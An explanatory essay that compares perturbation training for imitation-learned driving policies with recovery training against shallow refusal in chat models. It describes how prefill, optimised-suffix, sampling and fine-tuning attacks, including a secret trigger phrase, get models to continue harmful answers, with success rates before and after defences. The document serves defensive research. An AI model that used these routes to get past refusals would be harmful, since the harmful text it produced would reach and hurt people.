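# What self-driving perturbation training suggests about robust refusal in language models

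## Background: imitation, drift and refusal

Perturbation training teaches a self-driving car to correct its own mistakes. Engineers show the driving model situations in which the car has left its proper path, each paired with the steering that brings it back. They do this because a model trained only on good driving often cannot recover once it drifts. Chat models have a weakness that looks similar. Many refuse a harmful request when they write the reply from the beginning, but continue a harmful reply that has already been started. How much the driving work can teach about refusal depends on how alike the two problems are, and judging that requires some basic concepts from both fields.

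A *policy* is a trained model seen as a rule that picks the next action from the current *state*. In a car, the action is a steering command and the state is the car's situation on the road. In a chat model, the action is the next small piece of text and the state is the user's request and the reply so far.

### Cloning a driver

The simplest way to get a driving policy is to copy a person. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions in the states the expert reached. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) treat this as supervised learning, in which training adjusts a function's parameters to fit pairs of observations and expert actions. This assumes that the expert drives well and that a good enough copy will too.

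NVIDIA did this on public roads with DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They filmed the road from behind the windscreen and recorded the driver's steering from the car's internal data network, collecting about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. For training, they used only the stretches where the driver was staying in lane, sampled at ten frames a second. A network with about 250,000 parameters predicted a steering value from each frame, and training adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between that value and the driver's. The network learned to detect road edges from the steering data, without any labels marking them.

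A log of skilled human driving doesn't show how to correct a mistake, because the driver keeps the car on course. Pomerleau had already encountered this problem in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* with ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a converted van after about five minutes of watching a person drive. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the view from a metre to the left with the van pointing at the verge, and the log held no steering command for that view. Bojarski and colleagues write that data from the human driver alone "is not sufficient" and that the car would slowly drift off the road.

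Both teams filled this gap with artificially shifted camera views. Each shifted view is an example of an *injected deviation*, a departure from good behaviour deliberately added to training. The teams paired each deviation with a *recovery label*, the behaviour the policy should produce from there. The deviated state and its label together make a *recovery example*.

The underlying problem is called *covariate shift* ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). It is the difference between the states in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts by itself. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) describe a policy that does well on its training data but fails in states that are new to it, so the car drifts away from a good path, sometimes with catastrophic effects. The policy causes the shift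 itself, which makes the problem worse. A program that mislabels a photograph doesn't change which photograph it gets next, but a driving policy that steers slightly too far left gets its next picture from slightly too far left.

A good score on recorded frames can mislead. An *open-loop test* scores single predictions on recorded states, while a *closed-loop test* lets the policy act, so its actions affect the states it faces next. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) reports an average steering error of about 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a policy cloned in a driving simulator. The policy copies very closely, but Kieto points out that this does not by itself show that it can drive.

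### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result and presents a second one.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst). Let e be the chance, per step, that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert reached. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²e. If e is instead averaged over the states the policy reaches by its own actions, the excess is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong action affects only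 the cost of its own step, u is 1 and the bound is Te.

Over T steps, the cloned policy has at most about a Te chance of making any mistake. After a mistake, it may be in a state the expert never showed it, where its training guarantees nothing. In the worst case it does badly on every remaining step, and there can be nearly T of those, so its expected loss can reach about T²e. If a policy instead has the low error rate e on the states it reaches itself, that rate already includes its behaviour after a mistake. Its expected loss is then the expected number of mistakes times the loss from each.

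If a policy goes wrong once in a thousand steps (e = 0.001) on a task of 100 steps (T = 100), the cloning bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. The bound on the policy's own states, with u = 1, is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Both bounds apply to averages over many runs, so an excess of 10 could mean that about one run in ten goes wrong near the start and stays wrong to the end.

The quadratic bound reflects a real way that mistakes can compound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a policy predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The formula they give fits a policy that carries a yes-or-no value forward and occasionally flips it, after which every step is wrong until the next flip. With the same e and T, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. This is roughly half the bound, as one would expect if the first mistake comes about halfway through on average.

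Still, the bounds lean on assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal for a comparison between cars and text:

- **The expert has to be able to recover.** If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u is itself as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. Ross and colleagues say so.
- **The two error rates are different quantities.** Getting down to e on the policy's own states is the hard part. Their DAgger procedure, in which an expert labels states that the learner has reached, is one way to attempt it.
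- **An "error" is an outright disagreement with the expert.** This suits button presses and pieces of text. It suits a steering wheel badly, since no copy matches an angle to the last decimal.

Later theoretical results for steering are worse than the classic bound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. They also prove that plain cloning avoids this exponential growth when the expert's data are spread widely enough, which gives some support to collecting data that includes deviations.

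A policy can also do much better than its upper bound. Kieto's policy makes twenty decisions a second, so one minute of driving is 1,200 steps. At e = 0.001, the cloning bound for that minute is 1,440, which is above the maximum possible total of 1,200 and so rules nothing out. Yet the policy learned from about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, with no added recovery examples, and then drove for hours without a collision. This is limited evidence, because the car was alone on the road and Kieto classes the result as observed rather than measured. The training drives also began up to a quarter of a metre and three degrees off the line, so the data were not perfectly centred.

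Two video games show the failure more plainly. Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in a kart racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover. They also cloned an expert program at Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped over obstacles from well back, so the clone would get stuck against an obstacle because no example started there. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why current driving models fail at simple turns, still describes cloned policies as compounding their errors in states the driver never visited. It adds that most later-stage training of such models still uses logged states.

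### How a chat model writes and learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) quotes a refusal that is 325 tokens long. If the model is treated as a policy, each token is an action, and the refusal is a sequence of 325 actions, each taken in a state that contains all the earlier ones.

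Ross and colleagues had treated text this way long before chat models. They had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for one letter to help with the next, and called the task a degenerate form of imitation learning. Training on the program's own guesses raised letter accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%, a small gain compared with the kart, where the same procedure ended the falls altogether. But only a little of the input in the handwriting task came from the program's earlier output, while in a chat reply the model's own words make up more of the input with every step.

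Developers first train a *base model*, which learns only to continue text, and then teach it to decline harmful requests. One method is to have it imitate replies that people wrote, which is behaviour cloning. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own replies and training rewards those that fit human preferences. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so both methods also have to avoid *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests.

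Qi and colleagues explain why neither method, as developers normally apply it, covers a reply that has already gone wrong. People who write model refusals refuse from the first word, because it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. Their examples therefore lack that state, just as a log of centred driving lacks views from the edge of the road. Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own states, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise there. On a set of harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The second bound above covers only states that a policy reaches by itself, so it doesn't apply when somebody else picks the state.

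### When the reply has already begun

A user can easily choose the first words of a model's reply with *prefill*, which is text placed at the start of the reply before the model begins to generate. The model continues from where that text stops. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers using older Claude models, recommends prefill for skipping preambles and keeping the output in a fixed format. An attacker can also use it to supply the opening of a harmful answer.

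*Adversarial continuation* is harmful text that follows from a partial reply an attacker has supplied or induced. An attacker can induce a partial reply without access to the reply itself. Qi and colleagues describe attacks that optimise the wording of the request until an agreeable opening becomes likely, and others that sample many replies until one lacks the usual refusal. In each case, *depth* is the number of tokens already in the reply when the model should refuse.

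The usual measure of robust refusal is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply under a given attack. It depends on the attack, the requests and who judges the replies, so figures from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. For each request, they started the reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer they had prepared, then let safety-trained models continue. The success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

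They also ran the reverse experiment, taking base models with no refusal training and starting their replies with a short apology and the words "but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. Setting the first few words apparently achieved much of what safety training had. The percentages are historical, since the models date from 2024 or earlier.

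Two later papers offer explanations for this pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that weakens at later positions in the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to consistency, which makes later refusal tokens less informative for learning, so training changes the model mostly near the start. The apology experiment fits the second explanation fairly well, since base models finished the refusal without being trained to. The 2026 paper also argues that harmful text inserted partway through a reply can have the same effect as an attack at the start.

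Some developers have blocked one of these attacks by removing prefill. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), by the software maker Agno, notes that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. This doesn't protect models with public weights, because whoever runs the model controls the generation. It also doesn't stop prompts that induce a model to write the opening itself.

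A car trained by imitation that has drifted a metre off its line can be seen as being in the same position as a chat model twenty tokens into a harmful answer, though this parallel is an inference from comparing the two literatures. Each is in a state that its good examples never contained, and each will still take some action. The Mario clone stayed stuck against its obstacle. Kieto's car steered back from large deviations, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The safety-trained models that Qi and colleagues examined differed from their base models mostly over the first few tokens, so deep in a harmful answer they continued the text much as a base model would. For both kinds of system, the question is what a policy does in such a state and whether training can settle that beforehand.

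## The basic training procedure, in a car and in a chat model

In 2018, a team at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, trained a driving policy, and in 2024 Qi and colleagues retrained a chat model in much the same way. Each team started from examples of good behaviour, introduced a deviation, worked out how to return to good behaviour from there, and trained the model on the result alongside ordinary examples. Neither team draws the comparison, so matching their steps is an inference from the two papers.

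### Bringing a car back to its lane

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an attempt to train a policy by imitation that could drive a real car. The training data was about 60 days of human driving, cut into some 26 million examples. A policy that only cloned this driving handled stop signs and traffic lights well, but it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, and it couldn't get back to its path after being pushed off it on a curved road.

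ChauffeurNet works from simple overhead drawings of the scene rather than camera images. A separate perception system produces the drawings from sensor readings, and they show the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for each other road user. The network takes these drawings, plus a trail of dots for where the car has just been, and outputs ten points for where the car should be over the next two seconds. A conventional controller works out the steering and braking that will follow those points. The drawings made the training procedure practical because the team could put the car half a metre to the left just by redrawing the scene. Raw sensor readings for a place the car had never been would have been hard to produce.

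Bansal and colleagues made their recovery examples, which they call perturbations, as follows:

1. Take a recorded stretch of good driving and keep its start and end points.
2. Move the point in the middle, which is the car's current position, by a random amount of up to half a metre along each axis. Turn the car by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way.
3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the shifted point and the end.
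4. Discard the path if it bends too sharply for a car to follow.
5. Mix the remaining examples into the training data, with one tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the policy doesn't pick up a habit of swerving.

The curve-fitting in step 3 produces the recovery label, a path nobody drove that leads back to the driver's original path. Because the shifted point is the car's present position, the swerve is already in the past. The network therefore receives the swerve as part of its input and is trained to reproduce only the return.

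The trail of past positions also caused a problem. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network can score well in training by continuing the slowdown already visible in the trail. When the network drives, the trail records its own driving, so if it never starts to slow down, it never gets the cue to stop. The team therefore hid the trail in half of the training examples, including those for the cloned baseline. They later tested the final model on 20 scenes with the stop sign drawn in and erased, and it behaved correctly in all of them.

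### Losses for the cases nobody should copy

Some of the fitted paths run through a parked car or over a kerb. The team kept these on purpose to give the network examples of collisions, which are almost absent from logs of human driving. The policy shouldn't copy these paths, though, so Bansal and colleagues added further *losses*, which are penalties that training tries to make small. These depend on where the predicted car would end up, regardless of the path in the example.

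For the collision loss, the network predicts how likely its car is to cover each pixel of the overhead map at a given moment. The loss is then

collision loss = average over all pixels of (chance that the car covers the pixel) × (1 if another road user is there, 0 if not).

An off-road loss penalises overlap with pixels outside the road, and another loss penalises any part of the car that strays from the target path, regardless of speed. The collision loss depends on the perturbed examples, because a network trained only on the log soon learns to predict positions close to the driver's. Those positions never overlap with anything, so the loss falls to near zero and the network learns nothing more from it.

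On an example whose path clips a parked car, the imitation losses pull the prediction onto the path while the collision loss pushes it off. To get around this conflict, the team uses *imitation dropout*, which switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, so that only the added losses count there.

To measure what each ingredient contributed, Bansal and colleagues trained five models and tested them in a simulator. All five did well at following a lane and stopping for signs and red lights. They differed in harder situations, with 20 runs for each. In the recovery test, the car approached a curve at various speeds, off-centre and pointing the wrong way.

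| Model | Training | Recovering from a deviation | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Cloning only | Never | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | In the slower half of runs | Hits it about half the time |
| M2 | M1 plus the added losses | In the slower half of runs | Hits it about half the time |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | In all runs | Hits it about half the time |
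| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | In all runs | Hits it in 10% of runs |

Training on perturbed examples raised the car's recovery rate from zero to half of the cases. Recovery in the other half, where the car was moving faster, needed a different balance between the losses but no new data. In the parked-car tests, neither the perturbed examples alone nor adding the extra losses with imitation still at full weight made much difference.

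M3 and M4 give imitation the same weight on average, yet only M4 learned to steer around the parked car. A plausible reason is that M3 trains on a compromise between imitation and the added losses for every colliding example, while M4 trains on about half of them with the added losses alone. But M3 did better when approaching a slow car at speed, where M4 twice tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

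Twenty runs per test is few, and the team chose the speeds and positions instead of sampling them from real traffic. The results therefore rank the five models fairly convincingly but don't estimate failure rates on a road. Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about M4's 10%, noting that in some of the runs the car approached so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the obstacle.

### A better driver with a worse score

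An open-loop test of the same five models gave clearly misleading results. The team took 10,000 recorded examples and measured the distance between each model's predicted points and the points the human driver passed through. M0, the plain clone, had smaller errors than M4, but in the simulator M0 never recovered from a deviation, while M4 always did.

Open-loop scoring can reveal that a model hasn't learned to recover if the test includes states to recover from. When the team scored predictions on perturbed examples, M0 had larger errors than M1 because its predicted path kept veering off, while M1's returned. On a log of good driving, the score mostly rewards close copying, which M4 had partly given up in exchange for behavior the log doesn't test.

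M4 also drove a real minivan on Waymo's private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns, according to the company's *Learning to Drive* (2018). Waymo didn't replace its existing planning software with M4, which was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning. The model couldn't do U-turns, sometimes got stuck while edging past things at low speed, and could be too aggressive in rare situations. Bansal and colleagues expected the next gains to come from exploring difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

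### Where refusal training stops

Before trying a remedy, Qi and colleagues measured how much refusal training had changed a model at each point in a reply. They compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models. For the comparison, they used harmful answers to their 330 test requests, generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed. At each position in an answer, they gave the chat model and its base model the same request and the same preceding text, then measured how much the two predictions for the next token differed.

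Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the base model's, it is

the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)).

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal word a 96% chance of coming first, the base model gives it 10%, and we group all other tokens as one alternative. The divergence is then 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.0.

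In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

Training can produce such a shallow solution because the chance of a whole harmful answer is the chance of its first token times the chance of the rest given that token. Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts and looks safe in any test that starts from an empty reply. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the chance of the harmful answer rises to 0.9. The remedy has to lower the chance of continuing a harmful answer from every point in it, or at least from many points.

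### Teaching a chat model to break off

Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one comes from a triplet: a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. They built 256 triplets and trained on them as follows:

1. Collect 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing collection of attempts to provoke a model, with none from the test sets.
2. Have the chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, write a refusal of each.
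3. Have a copy of the model with its refusals removed write a harmful reply to each.
4. In training, half of the time, present the request followed directly by the refusal.
5. The other half of the time, draw a number k between 1 and 100, put the first k tokens of the harmful reply after the request, and train the model to produce the refusal from there.

The resulting text is odd because the reply breaks off wherever the kth token falls and turns into an apology. Ordinary refusal training rarely includes such text, so someone has to create the examples, just as someone has to create examples of a car half a metre out of its lane.

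The danger is that the model learns to break off everywhere. To guard against this, the team added harmless requests from a public instruction dataset, together with the answers the chat model already gave to them. These act as an anchor. Write x for a harmful request, h≤k for the first k tokens of the harmful reply and r for the refusal, and x′ and y′ for a harmless request and the model's original answer. Training then minimises

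α × average of −log π(r | x, h≤k) + (1 − α) × average of −log π(y′ | x′),

where π(r | x, h≤k) is the probability that the model gives to the refusal after the request and the partial harmful reply. The term −log π is large when that probability is small: it is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for 0.9. The first average covers only the refusal and leaves out the harmful tokens before it, just as ChauffeurNet's training covers the return and not the swerve. The weight α was 0.2, so the harmless answers carried four times the weight of the refusals. Each training step used 16 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones.

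The training took only 160 steps, making ten passes through 256 triplets at 16 per step. The team had to apply it to a finished model because Meta hadn't published its safety-training data. They call this sub-optimal and would rather have mixed the examples in from the start.

### How much it helped

After training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions in harmful answers. This shows only that the model's predictions there had changed, possibly for the worse, so Qi and colleagues also attacked the model. The suffix attacks in the table optimise a string of text added to the request. The sampling attack generates many replies under different randomness settings and scores only the most harmful one. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests, and the other two sets come from the papers that introduced the attacks.

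| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

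In the prefill test, the requests were new to the model, and the harmful openings came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while those in training came from a copy of Llama. So the model had learned to do more than recognise 256 particular texts. However, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A reply that gave away something useful before breaking off could have scored 4 and counted as a failed attack.

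With no prefill, the success rate was 0% both before and after, so a test that starts from an empty reply couldn't have distinguished the two models. The parallel with ChauffeurNet's open-loop scores is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because in both cases the usual test included no deviated states.

The loss in usefulness was modest. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and the largest change was an increase. When the team put a harmful opening into every recovery example instead of half of them, the success rate of 40-token prefill attacks fell further, to 2.4%, and the win rate fell to 48.7%. None of these benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they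 reveal little about over-refusal. Peter Henderson, one of the paper's senior researchers, calls the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act" in an interview with O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, named this work one of three outstanding papers in 2025, but the paper's numbers come from a 2023 model.

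### Recovery examples repair what they resemble

The attacks in the table differ in how closely they match the training examples. Prefill matches them almost exactly, with a plain request followed by a harmful opening, and its success fell by more than 90%. In the sampling attack, the request is also plain, but the model produces the harmful opening itself, by chance. This attack's success fell by about 80% on HEx-PHI. A suffix attack adds a string of odd text to the request, which no recovery example contained, and its success on the same requests only halved. For both models, the suffix figures are averages over the three most successful of ten attempts, so they lean towards the worst case.

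The gains are smaller still for attacks less like the training examples. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. When the training prefixes were at most five tokens long, prefill attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with 5 tokens but 41.8% of the time with 40. A later paper, *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, reports that short insertions at any point in a reply can change whether a model behaves safely.

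ChauffeurNet shows the same pattern. The perturbed examples helped in the recovery test because both displaced and turned the car. On their own, they did almost nothing for passing a parked car, which requires leaving the lane centre on purpose and then coming back. They weren't enough even for the recovery test, since M1 recovered only in the slower half of the runs.

Qi and colleagues, by contrast, got prefill success below 5% with recovery examples and an anchor, without any extra loss for harmful content, possibly because their recovery labels were all good. A refusal is acceptable at any point in a harmful answer. In ChauffeurNet's training data, a smooth path back to the lane could pass through a parked car, and the model needed its added losses partly to correct for such labels.

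In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further on data of their own choosing, which changes the policy itself and not just the state it starts from. ChauffeurNet has no counterpart to this. For the original chat model, six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. After full fine-tuning on that set, the rate was 88.9% for the original model and 55.2% for the one with recovery training. When the attackers' data taught the model to comply only after a secret trigger phrase, the rates with the trigger were 90.9% and 80.0%, respectively.

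Recovery training protected fairly well against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the original model's rate of harmful replies rose to 23.4%, compared with 2.1% for the recovery-trained model.

Against deliberate attacks, Qi and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning loss that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values. Even without recovery training, it kept the rate to 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. It works only if the company that owns the model also runs the fine-tuning, and combining it with recovery training didn't consistently improve results. Prateek Mittal, another of the senior researchers, told O'Regan that deeper alignment is necessary for a more robust defence but not sufficient.

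### The two procedures, step by step

| Step | Car: Bansal and colleagues | Chat model: Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new network and about 26 million recorded examples | A finished chat model that already refuses |
| Good behaviour | The human driver's path | A refusal from the first token |
| Injected deviation | Current position and heading shifted at random | Opening of a harmful reply placed before the refusal |
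| Size of deviation | Up to 0.5 m along each axis and 60 degrees | 1 to 100 tokens |
| Recovery label | A smooth path back to the original line | The same refusal, starting mid-reply |
| Source of the label | Curve-fitting | The chat model itself |
| Quality check on examples | Discard paths that bend too sharply | None described |
| Part that training copies | The return, not the swerve | The refusal, not the harmful opening |
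| Protection of normal behaviour | Perturbed examples count one tenth as much as real ones | No harmful opening half of the time; 80% of the weight on harmless requests |
| Extra losses | Collision, off-road and others, with imitation dropout | None |
| Result on similar deviations | Recovery in no runs before, half with perturbed examples, all with rebalanced losses | Prefill success down from 42–57% to 3–5% |
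| Result on a less similar problem | Parked cars: no clear gain until imitation dropout | Optimised suffix: down from 36.5% to 18.4% |
| Cost | Larger errors on recorded good driving | Win rate down from 51.8% to 49.5% |

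## What carries over from driving to text, and what does not

Recovery examples helped both ChauffeurNet and the retrained chat model, but only some parts of the driving problem have a close counterpart in text. Others have a poor one or none.

| Part of the problem | Car | Chat model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, heading and surroundings | The request and the reply so far | Close |
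| Effect of an action | Moves the car, which changes the next view | Adds a token to the text the model reads next | Close |
| Good examples | Driving on the proper path | Refusals from the first token | Close |
| Behaviour outside those examples | Unreliable, for lack of training | Fluent continuation, learned from ordinary text | Poor |
| Source of the deviation | Mostly the policy's own errors | Often an attacker | Poor |
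| Stopping | Leaves the car where it has drifted to | Ends the harm, apart from text already delivered | Poor |
| Correction | A gradual return | A sudden change of direction | Poor |
| Evidence that something is wrong | Mostly the car's position | The words, the request and its purpose | Partial |
| After a recovery | The car is back on its path | An attacker may force another deviation | Poor |

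### Who has drawn the link

Several groups have applied imitation-learning theory to language models, but mostly for purposes other than refusal. Language models are trained to continue correct text but in use must continue their own, a known problem called *exposure bias*. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) compares this to the shift that Ross and colleagues analysed, and extends the analysis to long conversations. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to *agents*, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. In one version, a student model starts the task and a teacher model takes over partway.

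*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) directly measured the drift in two models trained to fix software by copying recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers, and compared the models' histories with Claude's. The gap widened as the task went on. This is evidence of covariate shift but not of compounding mistakes, because two histories can differ without either being wrong.

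Refusal researchers seldom use the self-driving literature. Lyu and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base their defence on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, come closer to the driving work. They cite an imitation-learning method by Cundy and Ermon that lets a model delete its own tokens, but they allow only one deletion per reply, partly to avoid treating writing as a sequence of decisions. Most of what follows about applying lessons from driving to refusal is therefore inference.

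### Missing from the examples, but not unfamiliar

Training sets for driving and for refusal both leave out bad states, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same gap in imitation learning. The problem persists in newer chat models. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning still left models relying heavily on the first words of a refusal.

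But a gap in the training data has a different effect in text. ChauffeurNet learned to drive only from driving examples, so it had little to guide it away from the proper path. A chat model starts as a base model that has learned to continue almost any text, so it can readily continue a half-written harmful answer even if its refusal data contains no such case.

Lyu and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 the start of a prepared reply and recorded the probability each model assigned to the actual next token. That probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, for harmful replies as well as refusals. Recovery examples for a chat model therefore have to override a strong tendency to continue the reply already begun, whereas those for a car mostly cover situations missing from its training data.

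### Why refusal training barely changes late tokens

The same tendency, which Lyu and colleagues call *autoregressive consistency*, may explain why ordinary refusal training has so little effect deep in a reply. A base model has this property on a set of replies if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Any finite reply satisfies this if t_c lies beyond its end, so the definition only matters when t_c comes early, which means the first few tokens largely determine the rest.

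They assume that the property holds for the replies in the safety data, and argue as follows:

1. A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. If we square the sensitivity of each probability to each score and add up the results, the total is below 2ε.
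2. Training changes the scores by adjusting the model's parameters. If the scores' sensitivity to the parameters is at most C, the probabilities at late positions have a sensitivity below C√(2ε).
3. The *gradient*, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, is a sum of contributions from every token in the reply. Late tokens contribute very little, so early tokens dominate.
4. A small update therefore leaves the late probabilities almost unchanged. They are still close to 1, so the argument applies again to the next update, with a slightly larger ε.

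According to their theorem, the trained model's predictions after t_c stay within a chosen distance of the base model's if the updates are small enough in total. The theorem covers both simple imitation of refusals and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

In imitation training, the push on the correct token's score equals 1 minus that token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, one-ninetieth as large.

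The measured probabilities were much less extreme than this, settling at around 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues call a "soft" version of their assumption. At 0.5 the push is still 0.5, and the limit in step 1 becomes 1, which rules nothing out. So the theorem gives a plausible reason why training has less effect on late tokens, but it doesn't establish how much less. It also doesn't cover training that moves the parameters a long way.

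In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the same pattern to position, arguing that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything after them. They also counted *base-favoured tokens*, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 near the start of a reply and 35 further on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation and formatting. The counts compare a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the version change.

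Penalising those tokens during generation cut the success rate of a four-token prefill attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that the base model's preferences help the attack, but it doesn't explain why those preferences survived safety training.

If learning is weaker on late tokens because they are predictable, a surprising late token should still teach the model a lot, but if position is the cause, it should teach little. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples put a refusal up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer, where a refusal would be very improbable under the base model, and 160 training steps were enough to change the model's behaviour there. That favours the predictability explanation, though it doesn't rule out some effect of position.

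### Recognising harm and continuing anyway

A driver can notice the car drifting and still turn the wheel too little. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found something similar in small chat models. Kwon trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity at the last token of the request. Kwon then started the model's reply with a short agreeable phrase.

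In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the phrase cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests. This result is partly expected because such models process text from left to right, so nothing in the reply can change what they have already computed about the request. The probe also shows that the model strongly represented the requests as harmful even when it answered them.

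With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of the harmful requests and answered 29. Higher harm scores correlated with refusal, but only moderately. The model's assessment of harm seems to influence what it does, but a firm opening overrides it.

To find out how, Kwon blocked the *attention* (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) that the first few generated tokens paid to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. The refusal rate was only 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the text, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention to the opening later in the reply. Kwon then repeated the early block in a base model, which had no safety training for the opening to disable. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary continuation. Safety training adds a fairly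 small tendency to refuse, which appears once the opening's influence weakens.

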